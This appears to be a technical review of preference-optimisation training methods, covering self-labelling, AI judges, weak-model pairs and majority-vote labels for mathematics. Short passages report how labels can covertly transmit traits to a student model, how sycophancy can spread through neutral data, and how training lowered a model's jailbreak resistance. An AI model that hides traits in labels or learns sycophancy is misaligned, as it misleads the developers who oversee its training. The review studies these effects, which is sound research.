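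Work on reward models supports the case for fresh answers. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on half of a human-labelled dataset. They sampled 64 answers to each of the remaining prompts, used the reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained a new reward model on these pairs and the human-labelled ones. Accuracy on held-out human pairs rose by up to about 2.3%, compared with the roughly 1% they quote for doubling the human data. The gains were larger when the first reward model was better.

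Fresh answers can also help a model that has already used all the gold labels. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) started with two models trained by DPO on UltraFeedback. The method, DICE, samples several answers to each prompt and pairs the ones with the highest and lowest implicit rewards. It raised the length-controlled win rate by 8.0 points for the model based on Mistral 7B and by 9.4 for the one based on Llama 3 8B. Developers with plenty of gold labels may therefore still want to add a self-labelled round after training on them.

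SPA's lead was smaller on other base models. It beat DPO on the seed by 2.1 length-controlled points with Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters), 0.9 with Llama 3 8B and 1.1 with Phi-3 14B. The raw win rate rose by 9.5 points with Llama, but most of that gain disappeared once the benchmark adjusted for length. On MT-Bench, SPA brought almost no gain in coding and made Mistral worse at mathematics.

### Labelling one answer at a time

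Developers often have a large SFT dataset with a single answer to each prompt, which leaves nothing to compare. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, label these single answers as good or bad with a method called SSPO. It builds on simple preference optimisation (SimPO), a relative of DPO that drops the reference model and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token:

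$$r_\theta(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens. On gold pairs, SimPO trains the winner's score to exceed the loser's by a set amount.

At each step, SSPO takes a batch of gold pairs and estimates a smooth curve for the distribution of the winners' scores and another for the losers'. It then finds the threshold $\delta$ that would misclassify the fewest answers, assuming that half of the unpaired answers are good. An unpaired answer whose score $r$ is above the threshold gets the pseudo-label "good" and the loss $-\log\sigma(r-\delta)$, which raises its score. An answer below the threshold gets "bad" and the loss $-\log\sigma(\delta-r)$, which lowers its score. This treats each answer as if it were paired with another whose score is $\delta$. Moving averages keep the threshold from jumping between batches.

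Lee and colleagues combine the losses on gold and unpaired data as

$$\mathcal{L} = \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{gold}} + (1-\gamma)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pseudo}}, \qquad \gamma = \max\big(\gamma_{\min},\, e^{-\lambda\tau}\big)$$

where $\tau$ counts training steps and $\lambda$ sets the speed of the change. Training begins almost entirely on gold pairs and shifts towards pseudo-labels as the scores improve. The lower limit, $\gamma_{\min}$, is the gold pairs' share of the data, which is about 3% in the smallest setting. This schedule matters only slightly: with Mistral and 1% of the gold data, SSPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 26.7% with it and 26.0% with $\gamma$ fixed at 0.5.

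One drawback of the loss is that the gradient weight on an unpaired answer is largest when its score is close to the threshold, so the answers with the least certain labels influence training most. This follows from Lee and colleagues' own gradient formula, although it contradicts their description of the signal as strong for answers far from the threshold.

### A theorem that needs nine standard deviations

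Lee and colleagues justify the threshold with a theorem about $n$ gold pairs. It assumes that the winners' and losers' scores have means $\mu_w > \mu_l$ and tails that fall off at least as fast as those of normal distributions with standard deviations $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_l$. Choose distances $t_1$ and $t_2$ so that

$$n\Big(e^{-t_1^2/2\sigma_l^2} + e^{-t_2^2/2\sigma_w^2}\Big) \le \alpha \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mu_l + t_1 = \mu_w - t_2$$

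Then, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, a threshold at $\mu_l + t_1$ has every loser below it and every winner above it.

The smallest UltraFeedback experiment had 611 gold pairs. With both standard deviations equal to 1 and 95% confidence ($\alpha = 0.05$), each distance must be at least $\sqrt{2\ln(2n/\alpha)}$, or about 4.5, so the two means must be about nine standard deviations apart. An exact calculation for normal distributions lowers this only to 7.9. With 6,113 pairs, the theorem requires a gap of about ten, because a larger sample is more likely to contain an exception.

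Preference scores are much less well separated. On their conference poster, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2026) describe "high overlap between winning and losing rewards" early in training. If the means were one standard deviation apart and the scores were normal and independent, a random winner would outscore a random loser 76% of the time, and the best threshold would misclassify 31% of individual answers. The theorem doesn't cover that situation, so it can't explain why SSPO works there. Lee and colleagues call it a conceptual foundation that applies once the model has learned a sufficient margin. The theorem also covers only the gold pairs' scores, while SSPO applies its threshold to answers from a different dataset.

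Using one threshold for every prompt is also a problem because preference training compares answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't determine how scores on different prompts should compare. A mediocre answer to a routine question may have a high average log-probability because it is easy to predict, while a good answer to an unusual question may fall below the threshold.

### What SSPO gained, and from where

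Lee and colleagues trained on 1% or 10% of the gold pairs from UltraFeedback, a medical dataset and a business dataset. The unpaired answers came from UltraChat, a collection of conversations for SFT, or from a medical or business equivalent. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. The best rival is the highest score among DPO, SimPO, KTO, SSRM, SPA and one other preference loss.

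| Dataset and model family | DPO, 1% gold | SSPO, 1% | DPO, 10% | Best rival, 10% | SSPO, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Mistral 7B | 17.0 | 26.7 | 18.0 | 19.1 | 30.0 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama 3 8B | 12.1 | 15.0 | 11.0 | 16.7 | 20.7 |
| Medical, Mistral 7B | 8.7 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 13.1 | 12.0 |
| Medical, Llama 3 8B | 2.6 | 5.1 | 7.8 | 15.7 | 17.7 |
| Business, Mistral 7B | 15.0 | 17.2 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 17.9 |
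| Business, Llama 3 8B | 2.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 5.7 |

The main claim is that Mistral-7B-Instruct trained using SSPO with 1% of UltraFeedback consistently beats strong baselines with 10%. This holds for the length-controlled score, where the best baseline reached 19.1%, but not for the raw win rate, where SPA with 10% scored 18.7% and SSPO with 1% scored 18.1%. The claim also fails on Llama 3, where SSPO with 1% scored 15.0%, behind KTO with 10% (16.7%) and just ahead of SSRM (14.9%) and SimPO (14.3%) with the same gold data as SSPO. On Phi-2, SSPO with 1% scored 7.2%, above every rival with 10%.

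In the medical comparison on Mistral, DPO won with 1% of the gold pairs and SSRM won with 10%. All these scores come from AlpacaEval's general prompts, so the specialist experiments test whether a model trained on medical or business data still chats well, not whether its medical or business advice improved.

SPA and SSRM performed less well here than in the papers that introduced them. On Mistral, SPA beat DPO by only 1.2 points with 1% gold data and 1.1 points with 10%. SSRM scored about two points below DPO on Mistral, and its MT-Bench score with 1% gold data was 5.4, compared with 7.6 for DPO.

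DPO had very little training at the 1% setting. One pass through 611 pairs in batches of 64 takes about ten updates, while SSPO made two passes through more than 21,000 examples, at a learning rate 20 times higher. Lee and colleagues chose the learning rates from a wide sweep, but ten updates can't change a model much. DPO also did not use UltraChat's answers.

A control experiment on Mistral gave DPO and SimPO the same unpaired data by adding an ordinary SFT loss, which treats every UltraChat answer as good and uses no threshold or pseudo-labels.

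| Method | 1% gold: length-controlled | 1%: raw | 10% gold: length-controlled | 10%: raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with SFT | 26.5 | 17.0 | 29.5 | 19.5 |
| SimPO with SFT | 25.1 | 16.6 | 27.3 | 17.3 |
| SSPO | 26.7 | 18.1 | 30.0 | 20.7 |

With 1% gold data, SSPO beat plain DPO by 9.7 points, and imitation alone accounted for 9.5 of those points. The remaining 0.2 is too small to distinguish from chance on 805 prompts. The pseudo-labels may have helped slightly more than this suggests, since SSPO shares SimPO's loss and beat SimPO with SFT by 1.6 to 2.7 points. But on Mistral, a developer with good SFT text could get almost all of the benefit by adding that text to gold-label DPO. Lee and colleagues ran this control only on Mistral.

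Training SSPO on all of UltraFeedback's gold labels raised its length-controlled win rate to 32.4%. The only other method compared at that number of labels was SPA, which reached 26.2%, so the result doesn't show whether DPO on the same gold labels would have done nearly as well.

The crossover is clearer in a toy task. Each prompt listed ten random words; the preferred answer was the shortest word and the rejected answer was the longest. The table gives test accuracy for DPO and for SSPO with 1,000 unpaired answers.

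| Gold labels flipped | DPO, 10 pairs | SSPO, 10 pairs | DPO, 100 pairs | SSPO, 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 84.1% | 84.6% | 96.0% |
| 10% | 69.5% | 84.0% | 78.3% | 93.1% |
| 30% | 67.3% | 69.8% | 68.2% | 73.3% |
| 50% | 57.1% | 75.7% | 55.4% | 56.3% |

With 1,000 clean gold pairs, DPO scored 98.6% and SSPO 98.3%. With 10,000, SimPO and SSPO both scored 99.6% and DPO scored 99.5%. So the unpaired data stopped helping once there were about as many gold pairs as unpaired answers.

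The labels in the last row are flipped half the time, so they carry no information about which word is better. SSPO's 75.7% with ten such pairs must have come from the unpaired answers, the choice of training settings or luck. The same things may have helped it in the rows above, which casts some doubt on Lee and colleagues' use of those rows as evidence that SSPO tolerates noisy labels.

### How errors feed on themselves

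Length bias is the best-documented self-reinforcing error. When Chen and colleagues labelled a first round of answers by implicit reward, the chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Training on such pairs makes the model write longer answers, and its updated implicit reward then favours longer answers in the next round. SPA's answers also grew, from 1,802 characters after DPO on the seed to 2,749 after two rounds, even though Kim and colleagues cut off training answers at 300 tokens, or about 900 characters.

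Discarding doubtful labels doesn't stop this, because a model can label a padded answer as better with high confidence. Choosing the best and worst of many answers can even make it worse. Pace and colleagues prove that if the annotator's estimated probabilities are never off by more than $\epsilon$, then with enough samples the chosen answer is better with probability at least $1-2\epsilon$, so an error of at most 0.05 would guarantee 90% accuracy. But the error has to be small on every pair. An annotator that overvalues length will tend to pick its longest answers as the best and its shortest as the worst, and its error is largest on those pairs. Gold labels that the model has already trained on are also a poor check, which is why the prediction-powered correction helped least in self-training.

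DICE's first remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to length from each implicit reward, set so that chosen and rejected answers have about the same average length. This reduced the difference in average length from 1,031 characters to −21. Its second is to mix some of the original gold pairs into every round, so that the model keeps learning from labels it didn't make. In SPA, a similar length penalty shortened the answers to 2,448 characters after two rounds, but lowered the length-controlled win rate from 16.2% to 14.5%.

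SPA's gains lasted for two rounds. In the third, the raw win rate rose from 19.9% to 21.1%, while the length-controlled win rate fell from 16.2% to 15.4%, well within the variation between seeds. The average MT-Bench score kept rising. Kim and colleagues stopped after two rounds on Llama 3 and Phi-3 because they had seen no improvement after that, and they report only the first round for Phi-2.

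## Labels from AI judges and from knowing which model wrote the answer

A model that labels its own answers mostly strengthens preferences it already has. To get outside preferences without paying people, developers usually have a stronger model judge each pair. A cheaper method is to generate one answer with a large model and the other with a small model, then mark the large model's answer as chosen without evaluating either. In the one experiment that tried both kinds of label on the same pairs, the two kinds worked about equally well for training an 8-billion-parameter model.

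### How a judge labels a pair

A judge can compare two answers side by side or score each one separately. *AIR* (2025) got its best DPO results from separate scores and a simple prompt. It also compared two annotators, each of which scored four answers per prompt. On RewardBench, a standard test of judges, a specialised reward model with 27 billion parameters scored 94.3 and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a general chat model, scored 84.0. Yet the chat model's labels gave better results on every benchmark, by 1.4 points on average, so a higher RewardBench score doesn't guarantee more useful labels.

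Judges also have biases that recur across a whole dataset. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) lists several from earlier research: judges favour answers in a certain position, long answers and answers that resemble their own, and their verdicts change with the wording of the prompt.

Position bias is the easiest to handle, because the developer can show the judge each pair in both orders. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) did this while trying to make a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write less like a machine. The judge gave the same verdict both times on 307 of 382 pairs, and only those pairs were eligible for DPO. After training on the first 89, the model won 18 of 24 blind comparisons and lost 2.

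This check removes every pair where the judge picked whichever answer came first. It removes only half of the pairs where the judge guessed, since two guesses agree half the time. It doesn't correct for length bias, because swapping the order doesn't change which answer is longer. The experiment controlled for length separately by pairing only answers whose lengths were within 100 characters of each other. Developers can use gold labels to correct statistically for biases they haven't thought of.

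### A judge's labels against people's

Few experiments seem to compare training on a large judge's labels with training on human labels for the same pairs. The nearest evidence comes from HH-RLHF, a dataset whose human labels are noisy. Training on labels from small trained language models or from a vote of reward models worked about as well there as training on the crowdworkers' labels, or better.

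*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time. This fits with Cui and colleagues' evidence that GPT-4 can stand in for one more human rater, but its mistakes are likely to be less varied than those of a group of human raters.

Some researchers have compared whole datasets instead. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study in which synthetic preference datasets beat human-labelled ones. But such datasets differ in their prompts and answers as well as their labels, as the 2025 paper's own experiment illustrates.

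### Five open datasets, one set of training settings

Djuhera and colleagues ran DPO on eight SFT models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model separately on five open datasets, using the same settings for every dataset, and tested the results on 12 general benchmarks and two code benchmarks. The table gives the averages for two of the models, with Llama's scores on MATH (competition problems) and HumanEval (short programs).

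| Dataset | Source of the labels | Size | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama, MATH | Llama, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | – | 50.1 | 56.6 | 12.1 | 57.9 |
| TuluDPO | GPT-4o ratings | 273,000 | 54.0 | 59.6 | 22.7 | 67.2 |
| ORPO | mixture of open datasets | 44,000 | 52.1 | 58.5 | 20.4 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 ratings | 60,000 | 51.4 | 58.4 | 18.8 | 61.6 |
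| HelpSteer | human ratings | 11,000 | 50.4 | 57.0 | 14.9 | 59.2 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | inserted bugs | 55,000 | 50.2 | 58.1 | 15.1 | 70.7 |

Of the five datasets, TuluDPO gave the highest average on all eight models. HelpSteer, the only one with purely human ratings, helped little, but this is very weak evidence about human labels. A model trained for one pass in batches of 128 received about 2,100 updates from TuluDPO and about 80 from HelpSteer. Many HelpSteer pairs also contain two answers of similar quality, and about a third of its prompts are mediocre or worse, according to the judge that Djuhera and colleagues used.

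Code-Preference-Pairs needs no judge because its creator put bugs into working programs and used the damaged copies as the rejected answers. These pairs gave both models their best HumanEval scores, raising Qwen's from 72.7 to 84.5. But reliable labels don't make up for a narrow range of prompts. Qwen's MATH score stayed at about 36 with these pairs, while TuluDPO raised it to 43. On IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions, the pairs lowered Llama's score from 72.5 to 69.9, while TuluDPO raised it to 80.4.

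### When a second judge disagrees

Djuhera and colleagues then scored every answer with a reward model called FsfairX. In four of the datasets, the rejected answer scored higher than the chosen one on 20 to 30% of pairs. This happened less often with the code pairs, perhaps because bugs are easier to spot than differences in helpfulness.

This isn't a measured error rate, because FsfairX is itself a judge. Its training data included UltraFeedback, which overlaps with TuluDPO, so it isn't an independent check on either dataset. Many of the disputed pairs may also be near-ties. Still, dropping them raised the average in all ten comparisons (five datasets, with Llama and Qwen) by 0.5 to 1.5 points, even though the models then had less data. Djuhera and colleagues didn't reverse the disputed labels, so it isn't clear whether FsfairX was right about them or the pairs were merely too close to be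 useful.

Selecting pairs by how strongly the reward model prefers one answer worked badly. On HelpSteer3, a newer dataset with human labels, keeping only the pairs with the largest reward gaps lowered Llama's average by 1.1 points and Qwen's by 0.7. Dropping disputed pairs raised the averages by 0.7 and 0.4 points, respectively.

The filter also failed as the only criterion for building a mixture. Pooling all five datasets and removing the pairs whose labels the second judge disputed gave averages of 51.7 for Llama and 57.8 for Qwen, below unfiltered TuluDPO. The full recipe, which also selected well-written prompts and restored the balance of tasks, reached 56.0 and 62.1 with 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO. Without the reward filter, the same recipe scored about three points lower, so checking labels with a second judge helped considerably, but only when the prompts were also well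 chosen.

### Marking the larger model's answer as chosen

GPT-4o's ratings for the Tülu 3 preference data cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues replaced both the judge and the strong models that wrote the answers. For each prompt, they took one answer from a small model and another from an even smaller model of the same family, and marked the larger model's answer as chosen.

Their delta learning hypothesis is that such pairs can improve a model that is already better than both writers. Let $\mu(x,y)$ be the quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Under the hypothesis, there are natural pairs with $\mu(x,y_w) > \mu(x,y_l)$ whose chosen answer $y_w$ is no better than what the model can already write, so imitating it doesn't help, but DPO on the pair still lifts the model above $\mu(x,y_w)$.

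This is possible because the DPO loss depends on the difference between two answers. SFT trains a model to imitate everything in the chosen answer, including its weaknesses. In DPO, weaknesses that both answers share largely cancel, and the model moves in the direction from the worse answer to the better one.

Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, give the clearest results, which are for Tülu-3-8B-SFT on GSM8K, where it solves 76.0% of the problems. The training answers came from Llama 3.2 3B, which solves 75.7%, and Llama 3.2 1B, which solves 44.4%. Training Tülu to imitate the weak models' answers lowered its score to 70.3% in one run and 46.4% in another. The larger drop presumably came from the 1B model's answers, since it left Tülu scoring only slightly above that model. DPO on pairs of the two models' answers raised Tülu's score from 76.0% to 81.5%.

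The 3B model scores only 0.3 points below the student on this benchmark, so it is barely weaker. A more convincing result comes from pairing Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which solves 66.2% of the problems, with the 0.5B version, which solves 39.2%. Training the student to prefer the larger model's answers raised its score to 79.8%. The prompts covered many subjects, so the student wasn't trained specifically on arithmetic.

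Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of Llama 3.2 3B, which raised its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7. As a control, they ran DPO with the labels reversed, which lowered the average to 63.2. These differences are small, but the direction of the label evidently mattered, so not just any preference training would have helped.

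### Why two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier that draws a flat boundary between two classes. Each model is a direction in a space with $d$ dimensions, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and the true one, $\theta^*$. A student learns to prefer the labels of a better teacher, $\theta_c$, to those of a worse one, $\theta_r$. On average, each update moves it along

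$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

Because $\theta_c$ lies closer to $\theta^*$, this difference points partly towards $\theta^*$, however bad both teachers are. The rest consists of the teachers' mistakes, which do the most harm where they reinforce mistakes the student already makes. That rarely happens in a space with many dimensions, because randomly chosen directions are nearly perpendicular. If the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of random teacher pairs will improve the student once $d$ exceeds 2,000. However, the teachers' mistakes build up if training continues for too long.

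Many labels in this example are wrong. If the teachers erred independently, they would disagree on 46% of points, and the better teacher would be right on only 61% of those. The annotators on HH-RLHF are about as accurate. That accuracy is enough here because the mistakes are close to random. Language models learn from much the same text and probably share many mistakes, so the theorem overstates how well this works in practice.

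### Two kinds of label on the same pairs

For the full-scale test, Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on about 265,000 pairs from each pairing of small models. They compared each resulting model's average score on 11 benchmarks with that of the official Tülu 3 model, which had trained on GPT-4o's preferences among answers from much stronger models.

| Preference data | Average | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | GSM8K |
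|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 57.2 | 12.2 | 71.3 | 76.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 15.8 | 72.5 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 24.9 | 75.0 | 81.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 36.1 | 78.6 | 83.4 |
| Tülu 3 data, judged by GPT-4o | 63.0 | 32.8 | 80.4 | 84.2 |

The best weak pairs matched the judged data overall, doing better on AlpacaEval's open-ended chat prompts and slightly worse on explicit instructions. Their 0.4-point lead means little, because Geng and colleagues tuned the training settings for their own data but used the Tülu 3 model as released. On OLMo-2-7B-SFT, the same pairing averaged 55.0, and that model's own judge-labelled dataset averaged 54.8.

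Both comparisons change the answers as well as the labels. A cleaner comparison kept the Qwen 3B and 1.5B answers and had GPT-4o label them. GPT-4o preferred the 3B model's answer in 80.5% of pairs. The model trained on its labels averaged 62.9, against 63.4 for the model trained on labels that always preferred the 3B answer. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave a higher score on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions (62.4 against 57.7), and a lower score on MATH (40.6 against 42.6).

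The model trained on GPT-4o's labels did noticeably worse on AlpacaEval 2.0, probably because its answers were about 200 characters longer and the benchmark corrects for length. The size rule doesn't consider length when choosing between answers. It can still teach a model to write longer answers if one of the models being compared habitually writes more, but in this dataset the chosen answers were slightly shorter on average.

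If GPT-4o's labels were all correct and the 19.5% of size labels that disagreed with them were random mistakes, the size labels would be only as useful as about 99,000 GPT-4o labels. But they did just as well as GPT-4o's, which suggests that GPT-4o labels beyond that number had stopped helping, or that many of the disagreements were over answers of nearly equal quality.

### From experiment to open models

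*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the Allen Institute's open models, describes using the method to train the reasoning model. Qwen 3 32B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen 3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones, both in reasoning mode. For the ordinary chat model, the developers added pairs labelled by a judge, and the two kinds of data improved the model in complementary ways.

According to Geng and Lambert, the team also made sure the pool of models writing answers included weak ones, and used the worst answer as the rejected one. This widens the gap in quality between the two answers, which makes them easier to judge correctly. Geng and Lambert report that the developers of SmolLM3, another open model, arrived at a similar setup.

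### When the larger model's answer teaches the wrong thing

Preferring a larger model's answers helps only if they are sufficiently better than the smaller model's. Geng and colleagues tested all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o rate their answers from 1 to 5. The trained model's performance rose with the average gap in ratings up to about 0.55, then levelled off. Preferring the 72B model's answers to those of the 32B or 14B model made the trained model worse than before DPO.

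With a gap that small, many labels must be wrong. In both failed runs, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers also fell together, which the DPO loss allows. Geng and colleagues suggest that this contributed to the failures, because it trains the student away from good answers when both writers are much better than the student. The quality of the chosen answer mattered less, provided that its writer was not much weaker than the student. Pairs whose chosen answers came from a 3B model gave larger gains than SFT on answers from the 72B model.

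A gap in style alone causes a different problem, because DPO learns it very well. In a toy experiment by Geng and colleagues, the chosen answer had three sections with bold headings and the rejected one had two. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote 5.9 of these sections per answer. SFT on the three-section answers lowered this to 4.4, while DPO raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. The result supports their hypothesis, as they argue. It also means that if two writers differ mainly in formatting, the student will learn formatting and may take it to extremes.

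The larger model can be worse on safety. Qwen 2.5 3B resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) less well than the 1.5B model, scoring 57.6 against 71.1. Training on the 3B-over-1.5B pairs, which were the best pairs for general ability, cut the student's jailbreak resistance from 90.1 to 74.7. The Tülu 3 data also lowered it, to 79.1, so the prompts account for part of the drop. Geng and colleagues attribute the rest to labels that rank the less safe model's answers higher.

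*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found much smaller benefits when it trained another student, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on several datasets and measured the average change over seven benchmarks.

| Preference data | Change in average |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 preference mix | +3.18 |
| OLMo 2, 32B over 1B | +1.32 |
| Qwen 3, 32B over 0.6B | +0.17 |
| Qwen 3, 4B over 0.6B | +0.15 |

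The Qwen 3 pairing that had almost no effect here combines the same two model sizes that the Olmo 3 developers used, so a large gap between the models isn't enough either. One likely reason is that when only two models write the answers, every trait that distinguishes them matches the label, whereas in a mixture of many models a given trait appears in both preferred and rejected answers.

Those habits can be hard to see in the data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the student picks up a tendency to agree with the user from pairs on neutral topics, including pairs of the kind used for Olmo 3. Geng and Lambert mention a cruder case where models introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen.

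### Traits that pass through the labels alone

In all these cases the trait could have travelled in the text of the answers. In March 2026, Magistrali and colleagues tested whether a judge can pass one on when the student writes the answers and they contain nothing but numbers. Student and judge were separate copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. The experiment had four steps:

1. The student wrote five continuations of a number sequence.
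2. The judge computed the probability of each continuation twice, once with neutral instructions and once with instructions saying that it loved a certain animal.
3. The continuation whose log-probability rose most under the second set became the chosen answer, and the one whose log-probability rose least became the rejected answer.
4. One student trained on these pairs with DPO, and another trained on the same pairs with the labels swapped.

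Both students then answered 50 versions of a multiple-choice question about their favourite animal. The effect size below is the difference in how strongly they preferred the judge's animal. Magistrali and colleagues don't state the unit, which is probably percentage points. The last two columns give the share of questions on which the student with normal labels favoured that animal more than the student with swapped labels did, so 50% means no effect.

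| Animal | Effect, round 1 | Effect, round 2 | Share of questions, round 1 | Share when the judge names its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 13.34 | 8.24 | 82% | 0% |
| Lion | 13.24 | 9.58 | 96% | 12% |
| Panda | 1.36 | 0.18 | 52% | 34% |

The labels clearly carried some information about cats and lions, but little or none about pandas. The abstract's claim that traits strengthen over repeated rounds held when the students trained by SFT on the chosen sequences, where the effect for lions grew from 2.26 to 3.72. With DPO, the effect shrank for all three animals.

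Magistrali and colleagues describe the channel as a single bit per pair. In the main experiment it could carry up to 4.3 bits, because picking a best and a worst answer out of five allows 20 outcomes. The judge also had to expose its probabilities, which most judges of chat answers never do.

The last column comes from a version closer to ordinary practice, in which the judge chose between two sequences. The effect was reversed for all three animals. Replacing the judge with a model fine-tuned to favour the animal, while keeping the instructions, gave 2% for cats, 84% for lions and 62% for pandas. A trait can therefore pass through preference labels on meaningless text, but the evidence that this happens with an ordinary judge comes mainly from lions. Magistrali and colleagues used the same underlying model for student and judge because earlier work had found stronger transmission that way,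 and they did not test a judge from another model family.

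## Mathematics with majority-vote labels

In mathematics, a model that labels its own answers has better evidence of which are correct than it does in chat, because a vote among many of its solutions is usually more accurate than a single one. Llama-2-70B-Chat, for example, solved 55.6% of the GSM8K word problems with one solution each, and 70.7% when Pang, Yuan and colleagues (*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, 2024) took the most frequent answer among 32 solutions. Training on the winners of such votes can therefore improve a model without an answer key, and in the most direct comparison it came within a point of training with the key. But this training can also ruin a model on problems that it rarely solves.

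### From a vote to a preference pair

Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a problem, of which five end in 18, two in 36 and one in 9. The rule in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) labels a solution with the most common answer, 18, as chosen and the solution with the least common answer, 9, as rejected. The effect of training on this pair depends on the true answer.

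| True answer | Chosen (18) | Rejected (9) | Effect of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | right | wrong | correct order |
| 36 | wrong | wrong | favours one wrong answer over another |
| 9 | wrong | right | reversed order |

If the true answer is 36, an answer key would still give a useful pair, with one of the two solutions ending in 36 chosen and any of the other six rejected. Majority voting doesn't produce this pair, and training on its label makes the model more likely to answer 18.

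A vote can go wrong through bad luck in the sampling, or because the model's usual answer is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate these causes for problems with two possible answers. Let $B$ be 1 if the answer the model would give most often in unlimited samples is wrong, and 0 if it is right. Let $V$ be the chance that a limited sample produces a different winner. The chance of a wrong label is then

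$$B + (1-2B)\,V$$

If the model is right 60% of the time, $B$ is 0, and a vote among nine samples gives the wrong label 27% of the time. With 33 samples this falls to 12%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote gives the correct label 27% of the time with nine samples and 12% with 33. Drawing more samples then makes a correct label less likely, because a small sample has a better chance of ordering the pair correctly by luck.

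### Training with the answer key

Iterative RPO, the gold-label method of Pang and colleagues, trains a model in rounds. For GSM8K, the current model generates 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems, and each solution is marked correct or incorrect using the answer key. Each problem gives ten pairs, each with a correct solution as the chosen response and an incorrect one as the rejected response. The human-written solution also counts as correct, so problems the model never solves can still give pairs. The model trained on these 55,000 to 60,000 pairs then generates solutions for the next round.

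The loss adds a term to DPO that rewards the model for making the correct solution more probable:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\,\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the length of the chosen solution, and Pang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1. Llama-2-70B-Chat's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 55.6% to 73.1%, 78.0%, 81.1% and finally 81.6% over four rounds. On the harder MATH benchmark, it rose from 12.5% to 20.8% over three rounds.

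Without the extra term, one round of DPO on the same pairs reached only 61.8% on GSM8K and 12.4% on MATH, slightly below the untrained model. On GSM8K, this training made the correct solutions less probable, which the DPO loss allows. Training the model to imitate only the correct solutions gave 65.2%, so it needed both parts of the loss. However, *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) found that the extra term helped when the SFT model was substantially undertrained, but lowered performance in the paper's own iterative DPO runs.

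New solutions helped more than extra pairs. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round raised the GSM8K score from 73.1% to 74.8%, while a second round with new solutions raised it to 78.0%.

### Replacing the key with votes

Self-Consistency Preference Optimization (ScPO) keeps the rounds and the loss but replaces the answer key with votes among eight solutions. Prasad and colleagues make three further changes to cope with the wrong labels this introduces:

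- They drop a problem unless its top answer gets at least half of the votes. In the second round the threshold rises to 70% for GSM8K and 60% for MATH.
- They multiply each pair's loss by the gap in votes between its two answers, divided by the number of solutions. The 5–2–1 example has a weight of $(5-1)/8$, or 0.5.
- They have a language model write new problems in the style of the training set. The new problems need no answers, and the vote threshold removes many of the ones that make no sense.

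The weights, which are similar in purpose to the confidence weights of Afzali and colleagues, raised accuracy in the first round by 2.5 points on GSM8K and 1.4 points on MATH compared with equal weights. In the second round, they raised it by about a point on each.

The method depends on answers with more votes being more likely to be correct. Prasad and colleagues measured this with Somers' D, a rank correlation that is 1 when the answer with more votes is always the more accurate one and 0 when votes are unrelated to accuracy. It was 0.80 on GSM8K and 0.68 on MATH. The correlation depended strongly on the number of solutions, rising on GSM8K from 0.39 with two solutions to 0.89 with sixteen.

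The choice of threshold trades label quality against quantity. Prasad and colleagues used the MATH answer key to measure how much more often the chosen solution was right than the rejected one. This accuracy gap equals the share of pairs in the correct order minus the share in reverse order, so it corresponds to $2q-1$ in the earlier rule for random mistakes. Multiplying the square of this gap by the number of problems gives a rough count of equivalent gold-labelled pairs.

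| Votes needed, out of 8 | Problems kept | Accuracy gap | Equivalent gold pairs | MATH accuracy after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,700 | 18 points | 220 | 15.4% |
| 3 | 2,400 | 44 points | 460 | 16.3% |
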